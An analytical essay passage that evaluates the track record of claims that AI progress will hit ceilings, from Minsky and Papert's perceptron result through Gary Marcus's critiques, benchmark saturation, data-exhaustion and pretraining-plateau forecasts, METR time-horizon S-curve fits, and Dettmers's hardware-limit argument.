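A simple *perceptron*, an early kind of artificial neural network, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable weights have severe limits. The usual illustration is a task called exclusive or, in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold *t*, the perceptron has to satisfy four conditions:

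- Both inputs are 0, so the output must be 0: 0 ≤ *t*
- Only the first input is 1, so the output must be 1: *w*₁ > *t*
- Only the second input is 1, so the output must be 1: *w*₂ > *t*
- Both inputs are 1, so the output must be 0: *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than *t*, which contradicts the fourth condition. No choice of weights works, so training cannot find one that does.

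An extra layer removes the difficulty. One unit switches on if at least one input is 1, another if both are 1, and a final unit switches on if the first is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could do more, but they doubted that studying them would lead to anything useful. They called this an "intuitive judgment" and wrote that testing it was an important research problem.

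People retelling this story often treat the theorem and the intuition together as a proof that neural networks were a dead end. According to the textbook Muehlhauser quotes, funding for neural networks soon dwindled to almost nothing. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a practical way to train networks with several layers, and today's language models have dozens of layers. This overturned the intuition after 17 years, though the theorem remains true. People who confused the two had no good reason to stop working on neural networks.

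### Lists of errors made by language models

In January 2020 Gary Marcus published easy questions that OpenAI's language model GPT-2 got wrong, and concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. GPT-3 later got most of them right. Marcus then compiled 15 problems that GPT-3 couldn't solve, and GPT-4, released in 2023, could solve most of those. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* tells this history, and adds that by early 2025 he was criticising ChatGPT for faults that newer models no longer had, because he had tested the free version.

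*Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* quotes Marcus's reply. He agreed that any given question was now more likely to get a correct answer, but he saw no reason to think that the underlying problem, the lack of a model of how the world works, had gone away.

Marcus and his critics were arguing about different things. A claim about a flaw describes an existing system and remains true of it after a better one appears, while a claim about a ceiling predicts what future systems won't be able to do. Marcus moved from flaws to something like a ceiling when he concluded that the whole approach needed replacing, and his critics took the disappearance of the flaws as proof that there was no ceiling, but neither inference is reliable. A company can fix a published list of errors by training on those questions, so a fairer test is to write new questions of the same kind after the model is finished.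 If the underlying problem remains, the model should do much worse on the new questions than on the published ones.

In a podcast in January 2022, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that when you push a table, an object on it moves too. His reason was that this is obvious, but no text explains it. Within about a year, chatbots trained on text were correctly answering that the object moves. His example was a bad one, though he can still argue that the chatbots lack the understanding of physics he had in mind.

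| Year | Claim | Outcome | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | No imaginable program can tell which "pen" is meant | Refuted by 2019 | 59 |
| 1960 | No machine plays chess in the full sense that people do | Results can't settle it | – |
| 1965 | No program can yet play even amateur chess | True at first, out of date in 1967 | 2 |
| 1969 | A single-layer perceptron cannot compute exclusive or | Circumvented by 1986 | 17 |
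| 1969 | Adding layers will probably lead nowhere | Refuted by 1986 | 17 |
| 2020 | GPT-2 gets a set of easy questions wrong | Still true of GPT-2, later models fixed most errors | Under 3 |
| 2022 | No model trained on text will learn that an object moves with its table | Refuted by early 2023 | About 1 |

More recent claims in the table seem to have been refuted faster. Part of this trend may be real, but part of it comes from leaving out claims that have not yet been refuted, since a claim from 2022 can be listed as refuted only if that happened within four years.

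### Grading the famous predictions

The most careful study of old AI predictions is *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014). It examines five cases and aims to establish, without hindsight, what a sensible person would have believed at the time.

One case is the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. Its organisers, who included Minsky and Claude Shannon, suggested that ten men working for two months could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. They had built computers, broken the problem into parts, and pointed to earlier successes. Armstrong and colleagues thought the proposal would have looked like the most reliable estimate available, but it turned out to be badly wrong.

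Armstrong and colleagues called Dreyfus's criticisms astoundingly prescient, although he had no background in computing and wrote to provoke. He had noticed a pattern of early success, lofty claims and then unexpected trouble, and he expected the optimism of 1965 to fade the same way. He stressed how much people rely on context and unconscious processes to recognise objects, and argued that computers could not deal with the ambiguity of ordinary language.

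That verdict dates from 2014, when computers were still bad at ambiguous language. Twelve years later, the same argument looks right about the programs of the 1960s, which followed hand-written rules, but wrong about computers in general. People can judge a claim that something can't be done to be right for decades and later judge it wrong, so any assessment of such a claim needs a date. Armstrong and colleagues also used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem where nobody could predict when a solution would come, and it was resolved in November 2026.

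Some claims of impossibility rule out little. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that machines can't match minds, because every sufficiently strong consistent formal system contains a true statement it can't prove. This puts no limit on how well a machine performs at anything. At most, it suggests that advanced AI would have trouble with self-reference. Bruce Edmonds's argument shows that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible circumstance, but it leaves room for a machine that does better than any human in every situation a human will ever meet.

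The obvious objection to the study is that it deals with famous predictions. People remember outsiders like Dreyfus who were right against the experts, and experts like the Dartmouth group who were badly wrong. This objection is partly answered by the fact that people were also overconfident in conference polls, where answers are counted regardless of fame. But the case studies can't show how often outsiders beat experts, because nobody counted the philosophers who attacked AI and were wrong.

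Armstrong and colleagues also had a larger collection of predictions, 257 from 1950 to 2012, assembled by searching online sources. Ninety-five gave dates for human-level AI. When dates beyond 2100 are left out, the experts' answers had a standard deviation of 26 years and the non-experts' 27, so expertise made no visible difference. More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. The collection may contain less independent evidence than it appears to, since Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts in one such collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit circle of futurists, and the people one interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012.

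### Two thousand claims by one sceptic

One way to avoid counting only famous claims is to count all the claims of a single critic. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, March 2026) covers the 474 posts that Marcus had published in his newsletter since May 2022. Language models extracted 2,218 testable claims and scored them against the evidence as of 2 March 2026.

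Anthropic's Claude judged all 2,218 claims individually. In a separate, more conservative check, OpenAI's ChatGPT grouped the material into 164 themes and compared them with documents published by AI companies. The two sets of results were then reconciled. No human checked the verdicts.

Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims that could be checked. He did best on specific technical faults, such as security weaknesses. In a discussion on the news site frontpage, davegoldblatt reported that the evidence supported 57 per cent of 120 claims about hallucination (a model making things up) and contradicted 41 per cent of 63 claims about an AI bubble. The evidence was strongest against Marcus's claims that deep learning was hitting a wall, and he made more of these claims as the evidence against them accumulated.

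Readers in the same discussion found serious weaknesses. The claims scored as supported included "loads of things scale, but not at all", which is too vague to test, and a trivial remark that a cat in a generated picture shouldn't have a human hand. Claude also recorded its verdicts without reasons or sources, so nobody can see why it accepted, for example, that the names of Tesla's driving software may cause deaths. davegoldblatt pointed out that there is evidence for that claim, but the dataset doesn't contain it. It is also odd to have language models judge whether a critic of language models is right. davegoldblatt conceded that the dataset was closer to "a structured first draft" than to a final verdict.

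A bigger difficulty for judging AI ceilings is that most of the examples concern current flaws. One claim from February 2023 is that the driver-assistance systems of the day worked only in easy conditions. That can be true without being evidence of what cars will do in 2030. A critic who uses ten true statements about errors to support one false forecast scores ten out of eleven, but misleads anyone who wants to know how far AI will go. One reader suggested linking such claims and giving less credit to true ones that support a false conclusion. That would make the dataset much more useful here, though somebody would have to decide which claims support which.

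The results on the bubble are already out of date. Share prices tied to AI fell sharply in early November 2026, and Marcus (2026) wrote that the bubble "may finally have popped". If he had predicted a crash without giving a date, the right score in March was "not yet". If he had predicted one by an earlier date, he was wrong. In any case, a fall in share prices isn't a limit on what AI can do.

Ed Zitron, a widely cited critic of the AI industry, did far worse. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026) finds both his predictions and his reasoning mostly wrong. In November 2024 he called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22 per cent in 2025. In January 2026 he said that AI models were basically the same as they had been a year before. Marcus and Zitron were both studied because they are prominent, and very different judges scored them, so their results can't be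 averaged into a success rate for sceptics.

Optimists' scores depend just as much on who judges them. The futurist Ray Kurzweil claimed that 86 per cent of one set of his predictions had come true. The Zitron article puts the figure at 7 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues asked volunteers to assess predictions from Kurzweil's 1999 book and found the predictions surprisingly good, but thought his own assessment very inaccurate.

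### Benchmarks as dated limits

A *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models. Its publication date and meaning are clear, and its makers publish it before they know how long it will stay difficult for models. A low score at launch shows a current flaw, but researchers can measure exactly how long models take to overcome it.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small game-like environments whose rules a player has to work out. When it appeared in March 2026, humans could solve all of them and the best models scored under 1 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Whether the limit has been broken depends on whether it applied to the model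 alone or to the model with the software its makers build around it. The second is usually more relevant to what AI can do in practice.

Scores also rose on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5 per cent when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it was no longer hard enough to tell the best models apart.

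Benchmarks sample abilities that are just out of models' reach and easy to measure. This makes short lifetimes likely, and lifetimes of 8 and 14 months make AI limits look very fragile. A test that models already pass is useless to the people who build benchmarks, and so is one on which every model will score zero for twenty years. They also need answers they can mark quickly and without argument, which makes it easier for companies to train models on similar tasks.

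The effect can be large. If AI lacks 100 abilities, 20 of which are suitable for benchmarks, models might acquire 18 of those 20 within two years but only 12 of the other 80. Someone who looks only at benchmarks will conclude that models overcome 90 per cent of limits within two years, when the true figure is 30 per cent. These numbers are invented, since calculating real ones would require a list of the abilities that AI lacks, which no one has. The ceilings on life expectancy that demographers set just above the existing record had a similar defect, because they too would soon be tested.

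Still, the two benchmarks are strong evidence against ceilings inferred from near-zero scores on new, easily marked tests. Anyone who argued in March 2026 that a score below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 revealed a basic incapacity had been proved wrong by November. Such a score is now very weak evidence that models will still fail the test in two years.

### Promises that failed or came late

People who expect AI to stop short can also list breakthroughs that researchers promised and didn't deliver. Simon's predicted chess champion took forty years instead of ten. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1962 that machines would cause explosive growth in science around 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, so his date had slipped by sixteen years in eight. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be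 substantially solved within a generation.

Muehlhauser traced many such predictions to their sources and found that some famous ones are as unreliable as the misquotations about chess. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Minsky vehemently denied making the prediction, and other researchers accused the reporter of inventing quotations.

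Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do. He added that people would keep their greatest advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, some kinds of unstructured problem-solving, and dealing with others face to face. The prediction failed badly. The qualification has held up rather well, in that no robot on sale in late 2026 can do a plumber's job in an unfamiliar house.

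The list of failed promises is also selective. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent thought it would take longer. Few people would say that such computers existed by 2022, so about 59 per cent of the answers were too early. That is a poor record, but the quoted promises make it look much worse because they leave out the large minority who expected a longer wait.

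More recent promises have also slipped. In 2016 Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and that people should stop training them. He is often misquoted as predicting that AI would eliminate radiologists' jobs within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists, so his advice was bad even on the longer estimate. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. That didn't happen on time, but by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

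Bar-Hillel had already described one reason for such delays. He warned against the "80% fallacy", the belief that the last fifth of a job takes only a quarter of the effort already spent on the first four-fifths. He thought that the last fifth of translation would take many times the effort of the rest, and that a few per cent would remain beyond any conceivable effort. Driverless cars show how hard the last part of a job can be. They could handle ordinary roads years before any company trusted them without a human driver, because rare situations cause the worst accidents. But Bar-Hillel's claim that a few per cent of translation would stay out of reach is another claim of "never", and it doesn't follow from the last fifth being hard.

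When a predicted AI capability is overdue, that is evidence that progress is slower than expected. It gives some support to the view that AI will still lack the capability in a few years, but very little to the view that it always will. Machine translation and computer chess both fell short of predictions for decades before they succeeded.

### What models still could not do in late 2026

Even the strongest models have gaps that newer versions have not closed. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge research by having them choose the better proposal in 92 pairs of AI safety proposals that experts had already compared. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for humans. In November 2026, Wang reran the test on newer models, which scored near or below chance (*GPT-6.2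 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*).

With only 92 pairs, these figures are imprecise. A score of 60 per cent means about 55 correct choices, and random guessing would do at least that well about 4 per cent of the time. Since it was the best score among several models, it is weak evidence that any of them could judge proposals. The lower scores in November don't show that models got worse. The gap between the models' scores and the human figure is harder to explain by luck.

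This gap is more interesting than a low score on a new benchmark, because the newer models had improved greatly at mathematics and coding without improving here. Research judgement is also hard to train. A computer can check a proof in seconds, but finding out whether a proposal was any good may take years, and experts disagree even then. If that is the obstacle, models may acquire research judgement much later than the abilities that benchmarks usually measure. But the limit has held for only three months, and a company that found an easy way to mark research proposals could close the gap quickly.

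## The record of forecasts that AI progress will level off

A forecast that AI progress will level off is broader than a claim that AI will never do a particular task. It is usually based on the claim that something progress needs, such as training text or faster chips, will soon run out. People can refute or circumvent such a ceiling like any other. It can also be *postponed*, meaning that the predicted date passes without a slowdown but the resource is still finite and may run out later.

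### Running out of text

Language models learn mostly from text that people have written, and companies have enlarged their training sets much faster than people write. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI compared the two rates in *Will we run out of data?* and concluded that high-quality text would probably run out before 2026. In a 2024 version they estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and expected companies to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

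Simple arithmetic gives a similar date. Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the estimated stock. If training sets double every year, they reach the full stock after log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 years, in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues thought the stock could be anywhere from 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, but that range only moves the date between about 2027 and 2030. The growth rate matters more. If training sets double every two years instead, the text lasts until about 2033.

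The first date slipped mainly because researchers changed their minds about which text was usable. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to train models about as well as books and scientific papers, and models could learn from the same text several times. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the effect of better data by training small models with every combination of public training methods and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Newer methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 3.7, and newer text cut it by a factor of 12.

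Filtering of a fixed stock of text can't keep improving forever. Patel and Han warn that this source of progress will stall if text written by AI models proves a poor substitute, though they have no particular reason to expect that. They also mention in passing training sets of hundreds of trillions of tokens. If that figure is accurate for the largest models, companies may already be using about as much text as Villalobos thought existed.

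The 2022 forecast was postponed, and it is too early to judge the one from 2024. Both rest on the finite supply of human writing, a limit that still holds. But companies have found a partial way round it, because a model can practise on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers without anyone writing more text.

### Reports that pretraining had slowed

*Pretraining* is the first stage of building a language model, when the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. A month later he told a conference that pretraining as we know it would end, because there is only one internet to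 supply training text.

Outsiders could not check this at the time. Two years later, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own measurements of *log-perplexity*, also called pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A model that always gave the right token a 50 per cent chance would score 0.69, and a perfect one would score zero.

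On this measure, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved for almost three years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) have similar scores. The exception was GPT-4.5, a much larger model previously called Orion. Raschka takes the same chart as proof that pretraining never plateaued. That fairly describes 2026, but the chart supports the reports for the two years before it.

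People who concluded that AI itself was about to stall were still wrong. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, two months before the reports. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on capability, and o3, a reasoning model, scored 149. By April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

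Pretraining had stalled at the leading company, but progress got around this ceiling through another stage of training. That stage may not have fully made up for the stall, though. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that, if pretraining loss stays the same, models that anyone can download improve about 52 per cent as fast as the best such models improve overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If that also holds for the leading companies, a permanent stall in pretraining would roughly halve the pace of progress.

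### An S-curve fitted to task lengths

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's *time horizon* is how long the experts take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that a curve that levels off fits the same data. An S-curve starts out exponential, grows fastest at a turning point, and then flattens towards a ceiling. Theirs had the form

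*h* = γ / (1 + *e*^−(δ₁*d* + δ₂))

where *h* is the horizon, *d* is the model's release date and γ is the ceiling. They chose the three constants that gave the smallest squared errors for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The turning point came out as 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. The best models released around June 2025 had horizons of roughly one and a half to two hours, so the fit implied a ceiling of three to four hours.

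The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The gap is less impressive than it looks because Ge and colleagues measured errors in units of time. A 10 per cent error on a model with a two-hour horizon therefore counted far more than the same percentage error on one with a horizon of a few seconds, and the fit depended almost entirely on the newest models. METR had fitted the logarithms of the horizons, which gives the two errors equal weight.

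There is also a mathematical reason to distrust a ceiling estimated this way. Well before the turning point, the formula is almost the same as

*h* = γ*e*^δ₂ × *e*^(δ₁*d*)

which is an ordinary exponential. The ceiling γ appears only multiplied by *e*^δ₂, so the early data determine the product but not γ itself. Doubling the ceiling and moving the turning point one doubling time later leaves the early curve unchanged. With a doubling time of seven months, a ceiling a thousand times higher puts the turning point only about six years later. Nobody can distinguish the two from early data, and any estimate of the ceiling depends on a few noisy points near the supposed turn.

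The forecast failed almost at once. By 4 February 2026, the date on the paper, METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5, released a few days after the last model in the data, at about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours the same month. The 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had only 19 tasks that took people more than eight hours, but even its lower end is above the implied ceiling.

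Ge and colleagues also offered a more complex model, which multiplied an S-curve for a model's basic abilities by another for reasoning. The curves had inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026, respectively. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026, so Opus 4.6 did little to test it. In November, METR published an update that used much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, while models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement. The predicted plateau had not appeared, at least on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

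The simple fit was refuted. The second model's prediction, that progress will plateau without further breakthroughs, is much harder to refute because a defender can call whatever kept progress going a breakthrough. Ge and colleagues said that they were not offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They wanted to show that METR's extrapolation was fragile.

Later work partly supports them on that. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, so a bend in the graph may come from the choice of tasks rather than a change in AI. But ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed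 for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, although individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

### How fast AI was improving in late 2026

The METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining results of OpenAI's 13 published models. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. Perplexity itself, which is *e* raised to that number, fell by 2 per cent a year in the first period and 14 per cent a year in the second. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of computing power.

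The ratio of seven probably exaggerates the change in AI as a whole. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the slow stretch was abnormal and the fast one is partly catch-up. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph comes from OpenAI's method of measurement, and the company admits that its test text, taken from its own code, was small. The bend also does not appear in two broader indices of model capabilities, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

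Those indices suggest something closer to a doubling. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic's speed-up might then have come from getting reasoning models a year late, rather than from AI helping to build AI. METR favours AI assistance as the main cause. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, after an inspection inside Anthropic, estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration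 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. This matters for predicted ceilings based on computing power. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Outside estimates for GPT-4, released three years earlier, are around 2 × 10²⁵. If those estimates are right, several of the best models of 2026 used less than five times as much computing power as GPT-4.

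A forecaster who expected AI to level off when companies could no longer afford much bigger training runs was tracking the wrong quantity, or only one of those that matter. Computing power could still limit progress indirectly, since researchers need it to test new algorithms. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

All of this contradicts the claim that progress was levelling off in 2025 or 2026, but it is much weaker evidence about whether there is a ceiling further up. An S-curve is steepest at its inflection point, so the fastest progress on record could occur halfway to a ceiling as well as if there were no ceiling.

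### Scott Alexander's case against early S-curves

A common reply to graphs of AI progress is that "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" (S-curves). In his May 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential ends but denies that it must end just when somebody analyses it.

The essay gives three examples of forecasters who predicted too early that a trend would level off. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would flatten out, but in country after country they kept falling. The International Energy Agency repeatedly projected that new solar installations would level off, but they kept growing. Ge and colleagues are the third and most extreme example.

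Alexander also describes a trend that did level off. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, each replacing one that had reached its limit, and stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour. An American SR-71 spy plane set that record in 1976, and it still stands. Engineers could have built something faster, but no government wanted to pay for it. The record also depends on which aircraft count, because the rocket-powered X-15, which a bomber carried into the air, had flown twice as fast in 1967.

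Alexander defaults to the Lindy rule for a trend that nobody understands. The rule gives a trend that has lasted *t* years a chance of *s*/(*t* + *s*) of ending within *s* more years. Rapid AI progress had lasted seven years, counting from 2019, so the rule gave it a chance of 2/(7 + 2), or 22 per cent, of ending within two more.

The three failures, which Alexander calls a hall of fame, are a selected list, so they don't show how often people who predict a levelling-off are wrong. Energy forecasters have also overestimated growth. In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency expected up to 4,450 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2000, but the world had about 350. Olshansky correctly predicted in 1990 that gains in life expectancy would slow.

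Two of the examples also come from organisations that repeatedly revise the same projection. If a trend lasts twenty years and an agency predicts every year that it is about to flatten, the agency will be wrong nineteen times and right once, and a chart of its forecasts will look ridiculous even though the trend did flatten. South Korea's birth rate may have stopped falling in 2025, as Alexander acknowledges. The charts do show that sensing a trend has gone on long enough is a bad way to predict when it will end, and that claim doesn't require a random sample of forecasts.

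The Lindy estimate deserves the same scrutiny. By 1976, official airspeed records had been rising for 70 years, so the rule would have given a 3 per cent chance of the rise ending within two years, yet it ended that year. One bad result can't refute a probability, but this case, like the birth rates, was easy to pick.

As with other uses of the rule, the answer depends on the starting date. Counting from the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition gives a trend of 14 years and a 12.5 per cent chance that it ends within two more. Counting from the first reasoning model gives a trend of 20 months and a 55 per cent chance that it ends in the same period. Alexander's version of the rule also concerns how long a trend lasts before it changes shape, which includes speeding up. OpenAI's pretraining trend had sped up three months before the essay appeared, which sceptics did not expect.

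### Who has to prove what

Alexander places the burden of proof on people who say that AI will never reach some alarming level. He argues that they should either produce a model of AI progress and say where existing models go wrong, or accept the Lindy rule as a default. The demand for a model is reasonable, but the default is less one-sided than he suggests. If AI needs *s* more years at the present pace to reach that level, the rule gives a 7/(7 + *s*) chance that the trend lasts that long.

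| Years needed at the present pace | Chance that a seven-year trend lasts long enough |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 14 | 33% |
| 28 | 20% |

The default is to expect AI's current trend to last long enough to reach a level two years away, but not one 14 years away. Applying this default requires some idea of how far away the level is, and no one has a good scale for measuring that distance for abilities such as research judgement.

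Optimists often add that a new S-curve will take over when the current one flattens, as jets took over from propellers and reasoning from pretraining. This may be true, but it does not determine how long progress will stall between curves. The record temperature for superconductivity had not risen for 13 years when ceramic superconductors were discovered. OpenAI's pretraining stalled for almost three years, and AI kept improving only because reasoning models were developed in that time.

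Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about such successions that obscures this difficulty. They multiply several S-curves with evenly spaced turning points and show that the product keeps growing until the last curve reaches its turning point. But an S-curve grows exponentially long before its turning point, so in their formula every future technology contributes from the start, even though a real technology contributes nothing until somebody invents it.

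This is more worrying if the timing of new methods is luck. But the timing is partly a response to need, since companies move people and money to another approach when one stalls, and the AI industry has more of both than the ceramics researchers had. Without that money, progress can stop, as it did with airspeed when nobody paid for the next step.

### A limit from hardware

The most detailed recent case for a physical ceiling is *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) by Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI known for making models run on less hardware. He complained that people discuss artificial general intelligence as if computation were abstract rather than physical.

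Dettmers's argument starts from the fact that a chip has to bring numbers from memory to the place where it calculates with them. A larger memory is necessarily farther away on average, so it is slower and uses more energy. Chip designers therefore balance fast, small memories against slow, large ones, and Dettmers thinks they are close to the best possible compromise. By this account, the graphics chips used for AI stopped becoming much better value in about 2018, and later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as faster memory and less precise numbers. Going from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit ones speeds up the arithmetic each time, but only two halvings remain before a number is a single bit.

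Dettmers added that steady improvements in AI need exponentially growing resources. Companies could afford these while hardware also improved exponentially, but once it stops doing so, they have to pay the exponential cost themselves. Dettmers expected scaling to last one or perhaps two more years, and separately argued that general intelligence has to include physical work, for which training data is slow and expensive to collect.

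Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who also works on AI software at Together AI, replied the same month in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu did not dispute the physical limits but argued that current systems are nowhere near them. Fu estimated that recent training runs used only about 20 per cent of their chips' arithmetic capacity. Companies had also trained existing models on smaller and older clusters than the ones they were then building.

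The software improvements in Fu's first point could replace only about one year of growth in computing power. Raising utilisation from 20 per cent to an impossible 100 per cent would multiply useful computing power by five, and the computing power behind leading models had been growing four- or fivefold a year. Bigger clusters add more, but they require the spending that Dettmers expected to become unaffordable.

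A year later, the weak point in Dettmers's argument seems to be the link between hardware and progress. Pretraining loss has fallen faster, and Kaplan's figures suggest that better algorithms account for much of this. Dettmers had expected returns from algorithms to diminish too, but so far they haven't visibly done so. The engineers who expected optical lithography to fail 45 years ago made a similar mistake by assuming no change in the parts that other people were improving.

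The forecast of one or two more years of scaling runs until December 2027, so it is still undecided. The claim about physical work has held up better, because robots still lag far behind software. If AI automates most office work while robots remain clumsy, Dettmers could say that AGI never happened by a definition that includes physical work such as plumbing, but many people who had relied on the essay's title would feel misled.

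### How forecasters have done

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record on short-term questions, how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3 per cent chance on average, and the AI experts 8.6 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks.

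This is better evidence than a list of famous blunders, because the institute fixed the questions before anyone knew the answers. But it covers only abilities that were easy to turn into a question with a date, which favours tasks that AI masters first. The same forecasters were not too pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did.

People who follow AI closely have made errors in both directions. Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting time horizons of eight hours by then. Progress turned out to be only about 50 per cent faster than the historical rate. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within two months she thought a horizon of over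 100 hours was more likely.

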